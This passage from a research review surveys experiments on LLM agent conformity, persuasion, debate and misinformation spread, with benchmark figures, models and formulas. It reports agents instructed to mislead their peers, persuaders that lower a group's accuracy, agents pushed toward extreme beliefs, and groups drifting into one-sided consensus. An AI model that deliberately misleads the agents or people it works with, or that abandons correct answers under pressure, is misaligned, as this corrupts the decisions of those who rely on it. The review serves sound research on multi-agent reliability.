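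The models differ most on what happens when a correction arrives late. One modest piece of public evidence can reverse a cascade of any length. In DeGroot's model, if five agents with equal influence agree on a false claim and someone corrects one of them, the group moves a fifth of the way to the truth and stops there. In Friedkin and Johnsen's model, the correction has a lasting effect only if it changes something that keeps acting on the agent, such as a document in its context. In Granovetter's basic model of a riot, nobody can leave, so a claim that everyone has adopted stays adopted, even if the agent that started it has since withdrawn it.

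## Experiments on a single agent under persuasion or majority pressure

Every model in the last section uses an assumed rule for how one agent responds to others. Experimenters can measure that response by writing the other agents' messages in advance, so that only one agent is free to answer. Solomon Asch used this method on people in the 1950s. He asked volunteers which of several lines matched a reference line, after his helpers had all named the same wrong one. The volunteers went along with the group on about 32% of these trials, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), which repeats the test on language models.

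### Wrong majorities

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) turned Asch's design into a benchmark called BenchForm, with 3,299 multiple-choice questions, most of which need several steps of reasoning. Each of 11 models answered alone, then again after reading the answers of six scripted peers, who agreed either on the right answer or on a wrong one. In two further conditions, the peers had a track record. In "Trust", they answered five earlier questions correctly before agreeing on a wrong answer. In "Doubt", they got the earlier questions wrong and then agreed on the right answer.

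The conformity rate is the share of questions that a model got right alone but wrong after reading its peers' answers. For the largest model in each of five families, the rates were:

| Model | Wrong peers | Wrong peers with a good record | Right peers with a bad record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
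| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |

In the last column, the agent abandons a correct answer that all six peers share, which is an odd kind of conformity. After seeing the group fail five times, the agent may avoid the group's choice out of distrust. Small models gave way far more often, with Qwen2 7B abandoning 95.3% of its correct answers when the peers were wrong.

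These rates count every wrong answer, including ones no peer gave, and don't adjust for answers that would have changed anyway on a second asking. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) largely resolves this concern. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 23 models faced a unanimous wrong group, and when they abandoned an answer, they switched to the option the peers had named 83.6% of the time. A model picking at random among the three wrong options would match the peers a third of the time.

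The models tested on BenchForm are now old, but newer ones conform too. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that conformity grew as the number of reported participants rose to five, then changed little between five and ten.

Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, stayed closer to Asch's experiments by using pictures. Twelve open vision models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, had to say which of two lines, colours or boxes of dots matched a reference. The researchers kept only images on which a model, working alone, gave the right answer with probability 1. When they then inserted wrong replies from other participants, the probability of the wrong answer rose close to 1 in some models. The effect almost disappeared when half of the inserted replies were correct.

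*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) found nearly the opposite in a text version of the line test. Five scripted peers wrote the same wrong answer into a shared transcript before one of three open-weight models responded. When the prompt presented this as a routine task, conformity stayed between 0% and 0.9%. When the prompt called it a replication of the Asch experiment, gpt-oss-120B conformed on 83.3% of trials, while the two Llama models still hardly ever did. In those trials, gpt-oss-120B stated the correct answer and then overrode it. It may have recognised the experiment and reproduced its well-known result, although Bose notes that the model could also have taken the name as an instruction.

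Task difficulty probably explains part of the disagreement. Language models can easily compare line lengths written as numbers, whereas small vision models have to judge them from an image. Bellina and colleagues found that conformity rose steadily as they made the images harder, even though the models had judged all of them correctly when alone. They also limited each answer to a single letter, which left no room for reasoning.

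### Groups of 1,000 agents

Two news articles in August 2026 described agents following majorities on a much larger scale. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) covers one paper. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) covers the same paper and two preprints, one of which reports Bellina and colleagues' picture test.

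The result about 1,000 agents comes from *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), which *Science Advances* published in 2026. Each agent starts with one of two meaningless letters, k or z. The software repeatedly picks an agent at random, shows it a list of all the others with their letters, and has it choose a letter to support. The agent has no memory, and the list leaves out its own earlier choice. The prompt contains no request to agree with the others, though it calls them "your friends".

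The group's behaviour therefore depends on how one agent responds to a list. Let m be the share of agents holding k minus the share holding z. For nine of the ten models, the probability of choosing k roughly followed

P(m) = ½ · [tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β, the "majority force", measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If 75% of the others hold k, then m is 0.5. The agent picks k with probability 73% when β is 1 and 98% when β is 3.75.

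When β is below 1, a group stays near an even split. A group of N agents reaches full agreement in a reasonable time only if β is above about ½ · ln N, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In most models β fell as the list grew, which limits the size of group that can agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still above the required level at 1,000, the longest list tested. The preprint's timing data include only one run of 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents, and its claim about Claude 3.5 Sonnet is based on the measured β.

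Neither letter was right or wrong, so no agent in this experiment came to believe anything false. Agreeing on k is more like adopting a convention, such as which side of the road to drive on.

Dolan's article also says that majorities can lead agents to adopt unsafe values. That refers to *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), which replaced the letters with 100 pairs of opposing opinions and tested nine models. A model now has a lean of its own, h, and the rule becomes

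P(m) = ½ · {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

With β = 2 and a lean of h = 0.2, an agent whose peers are evenly split picks its favoured opinion 69% of the time. If 95% of its peers hold the other opinion, it picks its favoured one only 6% of the time. A large group that starts mostly on the disfavoured side therefore stays there, with about 94% of agents holding the disfavoured opinion. If β is still 2 but the lean is above about 0.27, the group moves to its favoured side.

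More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell inside this boundary for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for a ChatGPT model. When the researchers started groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side, the boundary predicted well which groups would stay on that side. They also added stubborn agents to a group of 50 and later removed them. Adding 35 shifted the group permanently on "gender self-identification" versus "biological sex classification". On renewable versus non-renewable energy, the group recovered even after 225 were added.

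In this paper, "misaligned" means contrary to the model's own leaning. The opinions are contested political positions, so the experiment did not test whether an agent would stop refusing harmful requests.

### Persuasion by argument

Scripted peers usually give little more than an answer, but in *Disagreements in Reasoning* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), one model argued with another. The persuader argued for a particular wrong option on MMLU questions that the target model had answered correctly. Some of the models were reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and the researchers could turn this off in several of them.

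When targets reasoned, the persuasion rate fell by an average of 7.8% if persuaders sent only their argument, and by 29.7% if persuaders that reasoned also sent their reasoning. But sending their reasoning made persuaders more effective, by an average of 21.1%.

Zhao and colleagues also tested why the working helps. The persuasion rate was 46.3% without it and 65.8% with it. The rate was still 62.3% when they replaced the working with meaningless filler of the same length, but it fell to 32.4% when they substituted working from a different model. They conclude that logical coherence drives the effect. However, the filler produced 16 of the 19.5 points of improvement, so length seems to account for most of it. The drop with mismatched working does suggest that targets can detect when the working doesn't fit the argument.

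The target had already answered all the factual questions correctly, so it was always right to hold firm. The experiment therefore can't show whether reasoning models also resist corrections. An agent that resisted corrections as much as false claims would be no more reliable in a group.

Geng and colleagues had a persuader use one assigned technique for ten rounds, on moral dilemmas and on the contested safety requests from their debates. GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its stated answers when the persuader supplied relevant facts and 65.7% when it appealed to empathy, both more than in an open debate. Claude-4-Sonnet changed between 15.1% and 29.3%, depending on the technique. The technique made almost no difference to how often actions changed, which for GPT-5 was in 40.0% to 43.9% of cases. A large shift isn't necessarily a loss of safety, because Claude-4-Sonnet often refused the risky requests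 and, according to Geng and colleagues, its refusals tended to convince the other model that the request was harmful.

In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is easier to make an agent more extreme about a belief it already holds or one it cares little about. Both agents in each conversation ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. One agent, the target, played a person with the traits of one of 3,309 respondents to a US survey. The other, the influencer, first drew out a belief that mattered to this character, such as "Retirement enhances quality of life." The target also picked an unimportant belief from a fixed list that included "Mountains are more inspiring than beaches." Over 30 turns, the influencer tried to make one of the two beliefs more extreme. In control conversations, it discussed the same belief neutrally.

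Every five turns, the target rated how important the belief was, how it felt about supporters and opponents, how much money and time it would give, and whether it accepted violent protest or would go to war. For each of these six measures, Seckin and colleagues calculated

Δ = (R_U − R_C) − (P_U − P_C)

where R stands for the important belief, P for the unimportant one, U for conversations in which the influencer pushed and C for the controls. Both kinds of pressure made targets more extreme, but Δ was positive on all six measures and grew during the conversation, so reinforcing an important belief worked better. Related beliefs became more extreme too, while the unimportant belief moved little.

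The subjects of the beliefs could explain part of the gap, since beaches are unlikely to provoke strong disagreement. The targets were also role-playing. Seckin and colleagues take the spread to related beliefs as a sign that the change was more than flattery or drifting numbers, but a model playing a character consistently would probably show the same pattern. The result applies most directly to personalised agents that copy a user's opinions.

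### Long exposure

In Geng and colleagues' reading experiment, the models' stances drifted although nobody was trying to change them. In a parallel experiment, the models searched for material themselves and changed fewer of their answers to the same political questions. Grok 4 changed 10.8% of its answers, less than half its rate after reading. GPT-5 changed 1.7%, compared with 13.5% after reading. Geng and colleagues point out that research agents keep short excerpts and summaries, so less of the original text stays in the context.

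The experiment did not include a condition in which a model answers twice with nothing in between. But GPT-5's answers to these questions seem fairly stable, given its 1.7%, so most of the 13.5% probably comes from the reading. The stated answers also tended to move toward the text's politics.

The models' answers kept shifting as the conservative texts they read grew from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens (word fragments), but with progressive texts the answers mostly shifted early or not at all. The models already leaned progressive, so they had less room to move in that direction.

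To find out whether specific information caused the drift, Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences closest in meaning to each question. On a small set of three conservative texts and ten questions, Grok 4 changed 90.0% of its answers both after reading the full texts and after reading them without the 200 most relevant sentences. They conclude that a text's general framing matters more than its facts on the topic. However, Grok 4 also changed 90.0% of its answers after reading only those 200 sentences. DeepSeek V3.1 showed no consistent pattern. The evidence is consistent with a model picking up a text's outlook from almost any large sample of it.

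### Why agents give way

Other agents' answers are evidence, so it can be reasonable for an agent to switch to them. Suppose an agent is 99% sure of one of two options and six peers all choose the other. If the agent assumes that each peer is independently right 70% of the time, their agreement favors the other option by (0.7/0.3)⁶, or about 161 to 1, which outweighs the agent's own odds of 99 to 1. The agent should then be only 38% sure of its original answer and should switch. If the six peers are copies that make the same errors, they count as one peer, and the agent should stay 98% sure. An agent that gives up a right answer may therefore be reasoning well from the wrong assumption that its peers are independent.

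Some results fit this explanation. Agents conform more on harder tasks, and in the study of 23 models a stated reason swayed them more than a confident tone did. One correct agent in an otherwise wrong group lowered conformity by 7.5 percentage points on MMLU, which the study attributes to what the dissenter said rather than to the loss of unanimity. But a careful reasoner should also hold on to its answer more firmly the surer it is, and Bellina and colleagues found no consistent effect of a model's confidence.

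*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) compares models' changes of mind with those of an ideal reasoner. When one model received opposing advice and could not see its own first answer, its confidence in that answer was 0.31 below the ideal, on a scale from 0 to 1. It changed its mind 87.9% of the time, compared with 83.8% when it could see its first answer. Hiding the first answer made a much larger difference with neutral advice, where the model changed its mind 35.2% of the time with the answer hidden and 0.7% with it visible. The agents in the groups of 1,000 never saw their own earlier choice, which may have made them more likely to change it when the group was evenly split.

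Agreeableness is another possible cause, since developers train models on human ratings that tend to reward agreement. Bellina and colleagues kept the evidence the same but told models either that other participants would see their answer or that nobody would, using 100 different wordings. Most models conformed more when others would see the answer, which reasoning from evidence can't explain. In Bose's test, a sentence describing the agent as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony raised Llama 3.3 70B's conformity from 0.4% to 46.2% when the prompt also named the experiment. But training text also includes many accounts of people conforming in public, so models could have learned this behaviour without being trained to be agreeable. A direct test would compare the same model before and after training on human ratings, and none of these experiments does so.

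Asking models why they conformed doesn't tell us much. When Weng and colleagues questioned agents that had conformed, Llama 3 70B acknowledged the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2 72B did so in 7 of 260. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) warns that such explanations probably echo the training data rather than reveal motives.

Agents may also simply continue a pattern in the text. The prompt in *LLMs Trust Their Own* lists seven participants, each followed by the letter C, and then asks for a single letter. A model could write C without considering the question. The strongest evidence for this is Hu and Qu's finding that most conformity occurs even without a speaker. The success of Zhao and colleagues' filler also suggests that the amount of text has its own effect. But Bose's models read the same wrong answer five times and ignored it, so copying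 isn't automatic.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) looks for internal traces of the original view in agents that gave in to their peers. In Qwen3.6-27B, the internal signal for the agent's original premise was 45% as strong as in agents whose peers had agreed with them, and in a Llama model it was 6% as strong. But mentioning a rival premise weakened the signal about as much in both models, even when the agent kept its answer, so a weaker signal is poor evidence that the agent has changed its mind.

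Repetition probably explains much of the conformity in these tests, at least in small models and on questions that are hard for them. It can't explain the difference between public and private answers, or the extra weight that agents give to reasons.

### What a scripted majority leaves out

Scripted peers never change their answers, so the agent under test cannot correct them. In a live group, an agent with the right answer might persuade the others before it gives in.

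The experimenter also decides how often the majority is wrong. BenchForm sets six wrong peers against an agent that knows the answer. This would be rare in a group of copies of one model, because most of the copies would know the answer too. GPT-4o's rate of 24.4% therefore measures how an agent reacts to a wrong majority, not how often a group of GPT-4o agents would answer wrongly. Weng and colleagues add that agents in real use may not see others' answers before giving their own.

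Live groups can also settle on a choice that no member would make alone. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied populations of agents that had to settle on one of two words. The size at which a group's choice became nearly certain ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. The researchers' university, City St George's, reports that Llama agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay". Asking one agent for its preference would not have revealed this reversal. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues could predict their groups' outcomes because they had measured one agent's response to majorities of every size, and because every agent saw all the others and remembered nothing.

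## Experiments on debate between agents

In a debate, unlike a test with scripted peers, every agent can both mislead and correct the others. Yilun Du and colleagues proposed the standard procedure in 2023, in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, describe its steps:

1. Each agent answers the question alone and explains its reasoning.
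2. Each agent receives the question again, with its own last response and the other agents' last responses. The prompt asks it to treat the others' reasoning as advice and give an updated answer.
3. The agents repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, often two.
4. A majority vote over the last answers decides.

Researchers hoped that agents would notice one another's mistakes, and in early tests on arithmetic and strategic reasoning, debating groups beat single agents. But the procedure combines an exchange of arguments with a vote, and a vote can beat a single agent even if nobody talks, as with the independent signals in the cascade model. To find out what the discussion adds, an experimenter has to compare the debate with a vote on the agents' first answers.

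### Debate against a simple vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, made this comparison with five copies of a small model on seven tests, including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. The average accuracies were:

| Model | One agent | Vote without discussion | Two rounds of debate | Five rounds of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
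| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Voting alone produced most of the gain that debate showed over a single agent, and longer debates did worse. For Qwen, though, the averages exaggerate the difference between voting and debate because of arithmetic, where its agents scored 99% by voting and 76% after two rounds of debate. On the other six tests taken together, they scored 73.2% by voting and 73.4% after two rounds. Three GPT-4 agents also scored about the same either way, with gaps of no more than one percentage point on four tests.

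Earlier papers reported that debate beats voting, but Choi and colleagues suspect that part of this advantage came from the software that extracts the final answer from each response. On a set of school maths problems, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0% with an older extraction method. When the agents had to write their final answer in a fixed format, which made it easier to find, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%.

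### Why discussion may leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect little benefit from discussion. Their argument uses a martingale, a sequence of random quantities in which the expected next value, given everything so far, equals the present value. An example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which rises and falls but on average is unchanged by the next bet.

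In their model, an agent attaches a weight to each possible answer and gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it, itself included. Let p be the agent's probability of answering correctly, S its total weight, n the number of agents whose answers it counts, and c the number of those answers that are correct. Its new probability is

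p′ = (pS + c) / (S + n)

If the n agents have an average probability p of being right, the expected value of c is np. The expected value of p′ is then (pS + np)/(S + n), which equals p.

Suppose each of five agents starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so p is 0.6. If all five answer correctly, p rises to 0.8. If only one does, p falls to 0.4. The expected value of p stays at 0.6.

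In this model, discussion makes a later vote slightly less accurate. A vote among the five agents is right 68.3% of the time before any exchange and 66.7% of the time after one. The accuracy falls because all five agents have moved in the same direction, so their errors no longer cancel as well.

Measured accuracy was only roughly constant. Over five rounds, the average Qwen agent's accuracy stayed at 80% on medicine but fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. Arithmetic fits the theory worst. Qwen agents were right 81% of the time when working alone but only 54% of the time in round 1 of debate, so either the first exchange or the debate prompt seems to have lowered accuracy considerably.

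The proof assumes that each agent is as likely to be right as the average of the agents it counts. That assumption fails when one debater is better informed. Suppose one of the five agents has a 0.9 chance of being right, the others remain at 0.6, and all five have the same total weight. After one round, the expected value for the other four rises to 0.63, while the informed agent's falls to 0.78. The informed agent's loss equals the others' combined gain, so the group's average stays at 0.66.

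One agent's extra knowledge helps the group only if the others give its answer extra weight or if it is harder to persuade. If the informed agent starts with a total weight of 20 instead of 5, the expected average rises from 0.66 to about 0.67. A stubborn agent with false information would pull the group toward the wrong answer in the same way.

The model also leaves out reasons, because its agents only count answers. A real debater might present a proof that the others can check, or quote a document they haven't seen. If agents can recognise good reasons, discussion should do better than the martingale model predicts. Choi and colleagues' results suggest that these small models rarely did so, at least when every copy had the same information.

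To see how much more accurate debates could be if agents kept their correct answers, the researchers ran a version in which agents could not change an answer once it was correct. This raised Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds from about 71% to 83%. The method requires knowing the right answers in advance and also preserves lucky guesses, so the gain overstates what agents could achieve by holding on to what they know.

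### Groups that share an error

In *Multi-LLM Debate*, Estornell and Liu (2024) model an agent as inferring the concept behind a question, such as the rule the question tests, and answering according to that concept. Each response from another agent changes how likely each concept seems, because the agent multiplies its initial estimate of a concept's probability by the probability of each response under that concept.

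The formula counts every response as separate evidence. Estornell and Liu prove that, as a result, enough similar responses will outweigh both the dissenting responses and the question itself. In a group of identical models, the chance that a round of debate changes the favoured concept shrinks toward zero as the group grows.

They then define a misconception as a wrong concept that seems to a model to explain more than half of the relevant questions better than the right one does. The more agents share the misconception, the lower the expected accuracy at the end of the debate. Adding agents is unlikely to help, as with a vote among copies of one model.

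In Choi and colleagues' account, discussion is as likely to help as to harm, whereas here it reinforces whatever most agents already think. In both accounts, the outcome depends heavily on the agents' first answers. A simple vote would also fail if most of those answers shared an error, but debate can do further harm by persuading the few agents with the right answer to abandon it, which removes the disagreement that might have warned a user.

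### Stronger and weaker models together

One way to avoid shared errors is to mix different models, but a weaker model may then mislead a stronger one. Wynn and colleagues tested this with groups of three agents running GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 7B. On its own, GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate and Mistral the least on all three tests. The table gives the accuracy of a majority vote before and after two rounds of debate:

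| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Llama | 74.8% → 74.0% | 82.6% → 81.0% | 93.6% → 94.6% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
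| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |

Groups made up mostly of stronger models sometimes lost accuracy. But when most of the agents were GPT-4o-mini, the losses were at most 2.2 points, about the size of the measurement uncertainty. The clear losses, of 6.8 to 8.2 points, were in groups of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent. Groups of three Llama agents, with no weaker model, lost about half as much, so the Mistral agent can explain only part of the loss.

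When one GPT-4o-mini agent debated two Llama agents, discussion helped on two of the three tests. Even so, the group scored only 68.0% on general knowledge after the debate, compared with 82.6% for GPT-4o-mini alone.

Across the experiments, agents that changed their answers moved from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Some of these changes would probably have happened without peers, since Hao and colleagues found that agents often change their answers when they reconsider alone. Wynn and colleagues also told agents that they would earn a point for each correct answer and should maximise their total. Agents did not clearly abandon fewer right answers as a result, and in many cases they abandoned more.

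### One misinformed but honest agent

In these experiments, agents made their own mistakes, so the researchers could not control how many started out wrong. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) instead gave some agents a false statement to read before the debate. They did not instruct any agent to deceive. This setup resembles a situation where an agent has found an inaccurate web page or misread a sales chart.

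The researchers used three open-weight models: Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. The questions came from three tests, which involved choosing which of two options completes a sentence, judging whether most people would consider an action ethical, and finding facts that require several steps to find. For each question, Llama 3.3 wrote a plausible false statement that didn't give the wrong answer outright. The debates used only the 395 questions whose statements two other models both judged misleading, so the misinformation was unusually effective.

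The false statements did harm because they were both false and relevant. Across all the material, before the researchers selected the most misleading statements, a relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 points. Irrelevant or empty passages usually lowered it by no more than 6 points. Writing the false claim as a rumour, a conspiracy theory or propaganda made little difference.

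Three copies of one model then debated each question. Unlike the agents in Du and colleagues' procedure, they spoke one after another, in the same order each turn. The first agent proposed an answer, and each later speaker either agreed or suggested an improvement. The researchers used two rules to decide the group's answer. Under "voting", the agents voted anonymously after the third turn and continued the debate if they tied. Under "consensus", the last speaker's answer counted.

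Becker and colleagues matched every debate with a vote among three copies that never communicated, the same number of which had read the false statement. Any difference between the debate and the vote shows the effect of debating. This comparison is the most important part of the design. If one of three agents has read a false statement, the group will usually do better than that agent would alone because the other two haven't read it, which could make debate look protective even if the discussion does nothing.

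For Llama 3.3 on the ethics questions, the accuracies were:

| Agents that read the false statement | Vote without discussion | Debate, then vote | Debate, last speaker decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 90.4% | 91.2% |
| One | 87.7% | 80.7% | 67.5% |
| Two | 35.1% | 56.1% | 56.1% |
| All three | 32.2% | 43.3% | 49.4% |

With one misinformed agent, debate never did significantly better than the matched vote for any model or test. On the ethics questions, it did worse for all three models, by 7 to 12 points when the agents voted and by 15 to 20 when the last speaker decided. Because the researchers made 72 comparisons, some would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the ethics losses remained significant for all three models when the last speaker decided, but only for GPT-OSS when the agents voted.

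Debate did better than the matched vote when most agents were misinformed. In that case a vote usually goes to the false answer, but in a discussion the agent that wasn't misinformed can persuade some of the others. When two or all three agents had read the false statement and the debate ended in a vote, GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS scored 5 to 24 points higher with debate than with the matched vote. Llama was less consistent, and on the sentence-completion test it did worse with debate than with the matched vote, however many agents had read the false statement.

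Discussion therefore seems to weaken the effect of a majority, whether most agents are right or wrong, much as averaging opinions would. How useful this is depends on how often most agents in a real group are misinformed. When no agent had read a false statement, discussion changed accuracy by at most 4 points, which fits Choi and colleagues' results. Discussion also used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, compared with 900 to 4,800 for the vote.

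### How the false answer spread

A misinformed agent could win others over because its argument is unusually persuasive or because it disagrees with them unusually often. Becker and colleagues separated these explanations by counting how often an agent that hadn't read the false statement adopted another agent's answer after disagreeing with it.

The misinformed agent disagreed with a given peer in 50% to 93% of cases, depending on the model and test, while two uninformed agents disagreed in only 7% to 39%. In disagreements on the ethics questions, the misinformed agent persuaded the other agent by the next turn only 20% to 25% of the time, compared with about half the time for an uninformed agent. The misinformed agent still caused more changes of answer because it disagreed much more often.

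An agent that disagrees with a peer in 80% of debates and persuades 22% of those peers would convert a peer in about 18% of debates. An uninformed agent that disagrees in 15% of debates and persuades half of those peers would convert one in fewer than 8%.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because an uninformed dissenter usually had the right answer, which Becker and colleagues acknowledge accounts for part of its advantage. A test of how the false statement itself affects persuasiveness would have to compare two agents defending the same wrong answer, only one of which had read the statement. The data do show that the misinformed agent didn't need exceptional arguments to spread its answer.

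Misinformed and uninformed agents influenced each other. On the ethics questions, the share of uninformed agents that gave the wrong answer rose from 16% in the first turn to 26–31% in the third. Over the same turns, the share among misinformed agents fell from 53–64% to 31–47%.

Other agents also adopted the misinformed agent's answer much more often when it spoke last (24% to 62% of disagreements) than when it spoke first (at most 17%). In a separate set of debates, the misinformed agent always spoke last, and for two of the models it seemed far more persuasive than its peers on factual questions. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers varied its position. Researchers who keep the speaking order fixed could easily mistake the effect of speaking last for the effect of a good argument.

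Agents that had accepted the false statement were hard to correct. In sentence-completion debates among five agents, only 10% to 36% of the misinformed agents that began with a wrong answer ended with the right one. Groups with an uninformed majority succeeded mostly by outvoting these agents.

### One correctly informed agent

Becker and colleagues also gave agents true passages that supported the right answer. On the sentence-completion test, correctly informing one agent produced 48% to 81% of the improvement from informing all three, while misinforming one agent produced 25% to 28% of the loss from misinforming all three. The difference was smaller on factual questions, and GLM-4.7 showed none.

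This could mean that true information spreads more easily than false information, which would be a strong argument for debate. However, a vote without any discussion can produce the same pattern. Suppose uninformed agents are right 80% of the time, informed agents 95% and misinformed agents 40%, and that their errors are independent. A majority vote among three agents then gives:

| Group | Chance that the majority is right |
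|---|---|
| Three uninformed | 89.6% |
| One informed, two uninformed | 94.4% |
| Three informed | 99.3% |
| One misinformed, two uninformed | 76.8% |
| Three misinformed | 35.2% |

In this example, one informed agent provides 50% of the possible gain and one misinformed agent causes 24% of the possible loss. These shares are close to the measured ones, even though no agent in the example persuades another. A correct agent needs only one other correct agent to win a vote among three, and it will probably have one because most of the others are already right.

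The shares also don't show how large the effects are, and a larger share of a small gain can amount to fewer points than a smaller share of a large loss. In this example, the misinformed agent lowers the group's score by 12.8 points, and the informed agent raises it by 4.8.

The adoption data don't show that the informed agent was especially persuasive either. When an uninformed agent disagreed with it, the uninformed agent adopted its answer in 32% to 76% of cases, compared with 25% to 88% for other dissenting peers. Few such disagreements occurred, so true information may still have a modest advantage.

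### Persuaders and stubborn debaters

In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) instructed an agent in each debate to mislead the others and found that its effect depended strongly on how persuasive its model was. In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) report that one persuader lowered a group's accuracy by 10–40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents or rounds did not reliably prevent this.

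Even without such instructions, an agent can sway others far more than they sway it. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* had GPT-4.1, Grok 4.20 and a Qwen model debate what was wrong with plants in photographs. Grok was among the least accurate of the three and changed its answer in only 1.3% of cases. Yet Qwen cited Grok's reasoning 324 times as the reason it changed its answer, while Grok cited Qwen's only 10 times.

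The paper concludes that an agent's persuasive influence does not indicate whether it is correct. But these totals don't show how often each pair disagreed, a problem that Becker and colleagues' adoption rates avoid. The totals also rely on agents' own explanations for changing their answers, which earlier tests of conformity found unreliable. Grok's resistance to changing its answers is easier to measure, and the averaging models predict that such an agent will pull a group toward its position whether or not that position is correct.

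### A predicted tipping point

A group can also become one-sided with no misinformed or adversarial member, if a slight leaning in the model grows as its copies read one another's answers. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, borrows a model of magnets from physics to predict when this will happen. For a choice between two options, let m again be the first option's share of the agents minus the second's. In the next round, m becomes

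m(t+1) = tanh[(λz · m(t) + h) / T]

plus some random variation. Here λ is the strength of conformity, z is the number of peers whose answers an agent reads, and h is the model's own leaning. T is the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The rule closely resembles the one that De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues fitted to larger groups.

The critical point is where λz/T equals 1. With a very slight leaning (h/T = 0.05), the group settles at a split of about 55% to 45% when λz/T is 0.5, and about 94% to 6% when it is 1.5. In a very large group, a small increase in conformity around the critical point would produce a sudden shift to near-unanimity.

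Debates usually involve three to ten agents, and in groups that small, chance variation turns the predicted jump into a gradual rise. Okawa found this in tests with 11 models, in which agents chose between two meaningless symbols or decided whether to give a task to "Jane" or "John". Even a weak leaning led to almost complete agreement within a few rounds at low temperatures, but not at high ones.

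The experiments showed a gradual rise, which is consistent with an underlying tipping point but doesn't demonstrate one. Lowering the temperature can also increase agreement without any influence between agents. Suppose agents ignore one another, so that λ is 0, and their leaning h is 0.1. At a temperature of 1, they split 55% to 45%. At 0.1, they split 88% to 12%, because each agent more consistently picks the option it leans towards. Agreement at low temperature is therefore evidence of influence only if it grows from one round to the next. It did grow in Okawa's debates, but the GPT models had a negative fitted λ, which means they tended to move away from their peers' answers. One-sided results in GPT groups may therefore come more from the models' own leanings than from contagion.

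The formula also implies that conformity grows in proportion to the number of peers. Okawa found less agreement when each agent could read fewer answers, which supports this for small groups. But in the experiments with up to 1,000 agents, most models followed the majority less strongly as the list of peers grew, so the formula probably needs an adjustment before it can be extended to large populations.

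Neither the choice of symbols nor the choice between Jane and John has a correct answer, so "biased consensus" in these tests means only that most agents chose the same option. Okawa also ran debates on two more realistic tasks. In one, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents recommended investments, and low temperatures led them to concentrate on American companies and earn lower returns. In the other, six agents judged which of two AI-written responses was better. At low temperatures, groups of GPT-3.5 agents quickly came to favour responses written by GPT-3.5, and their verdicts matched human judgements less often.

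## Experiments on pipelines and relayed messages

In a debate, agents see a wrong answer alongside the question, and often alongside rival answers. An agent in a pipeline may receive the same error as material to build on, without being asked to check it.

### How a guess becomes a premise

Suppose the forecasting agent from the earlier example is unsure how to read the sales chart and writes, "Probably 105,000 units, though the label is blurred." A second agent shortens this to "Forecast: 105,000 units". The procurement agent then orders materials for that many units, even though the number was a guess.

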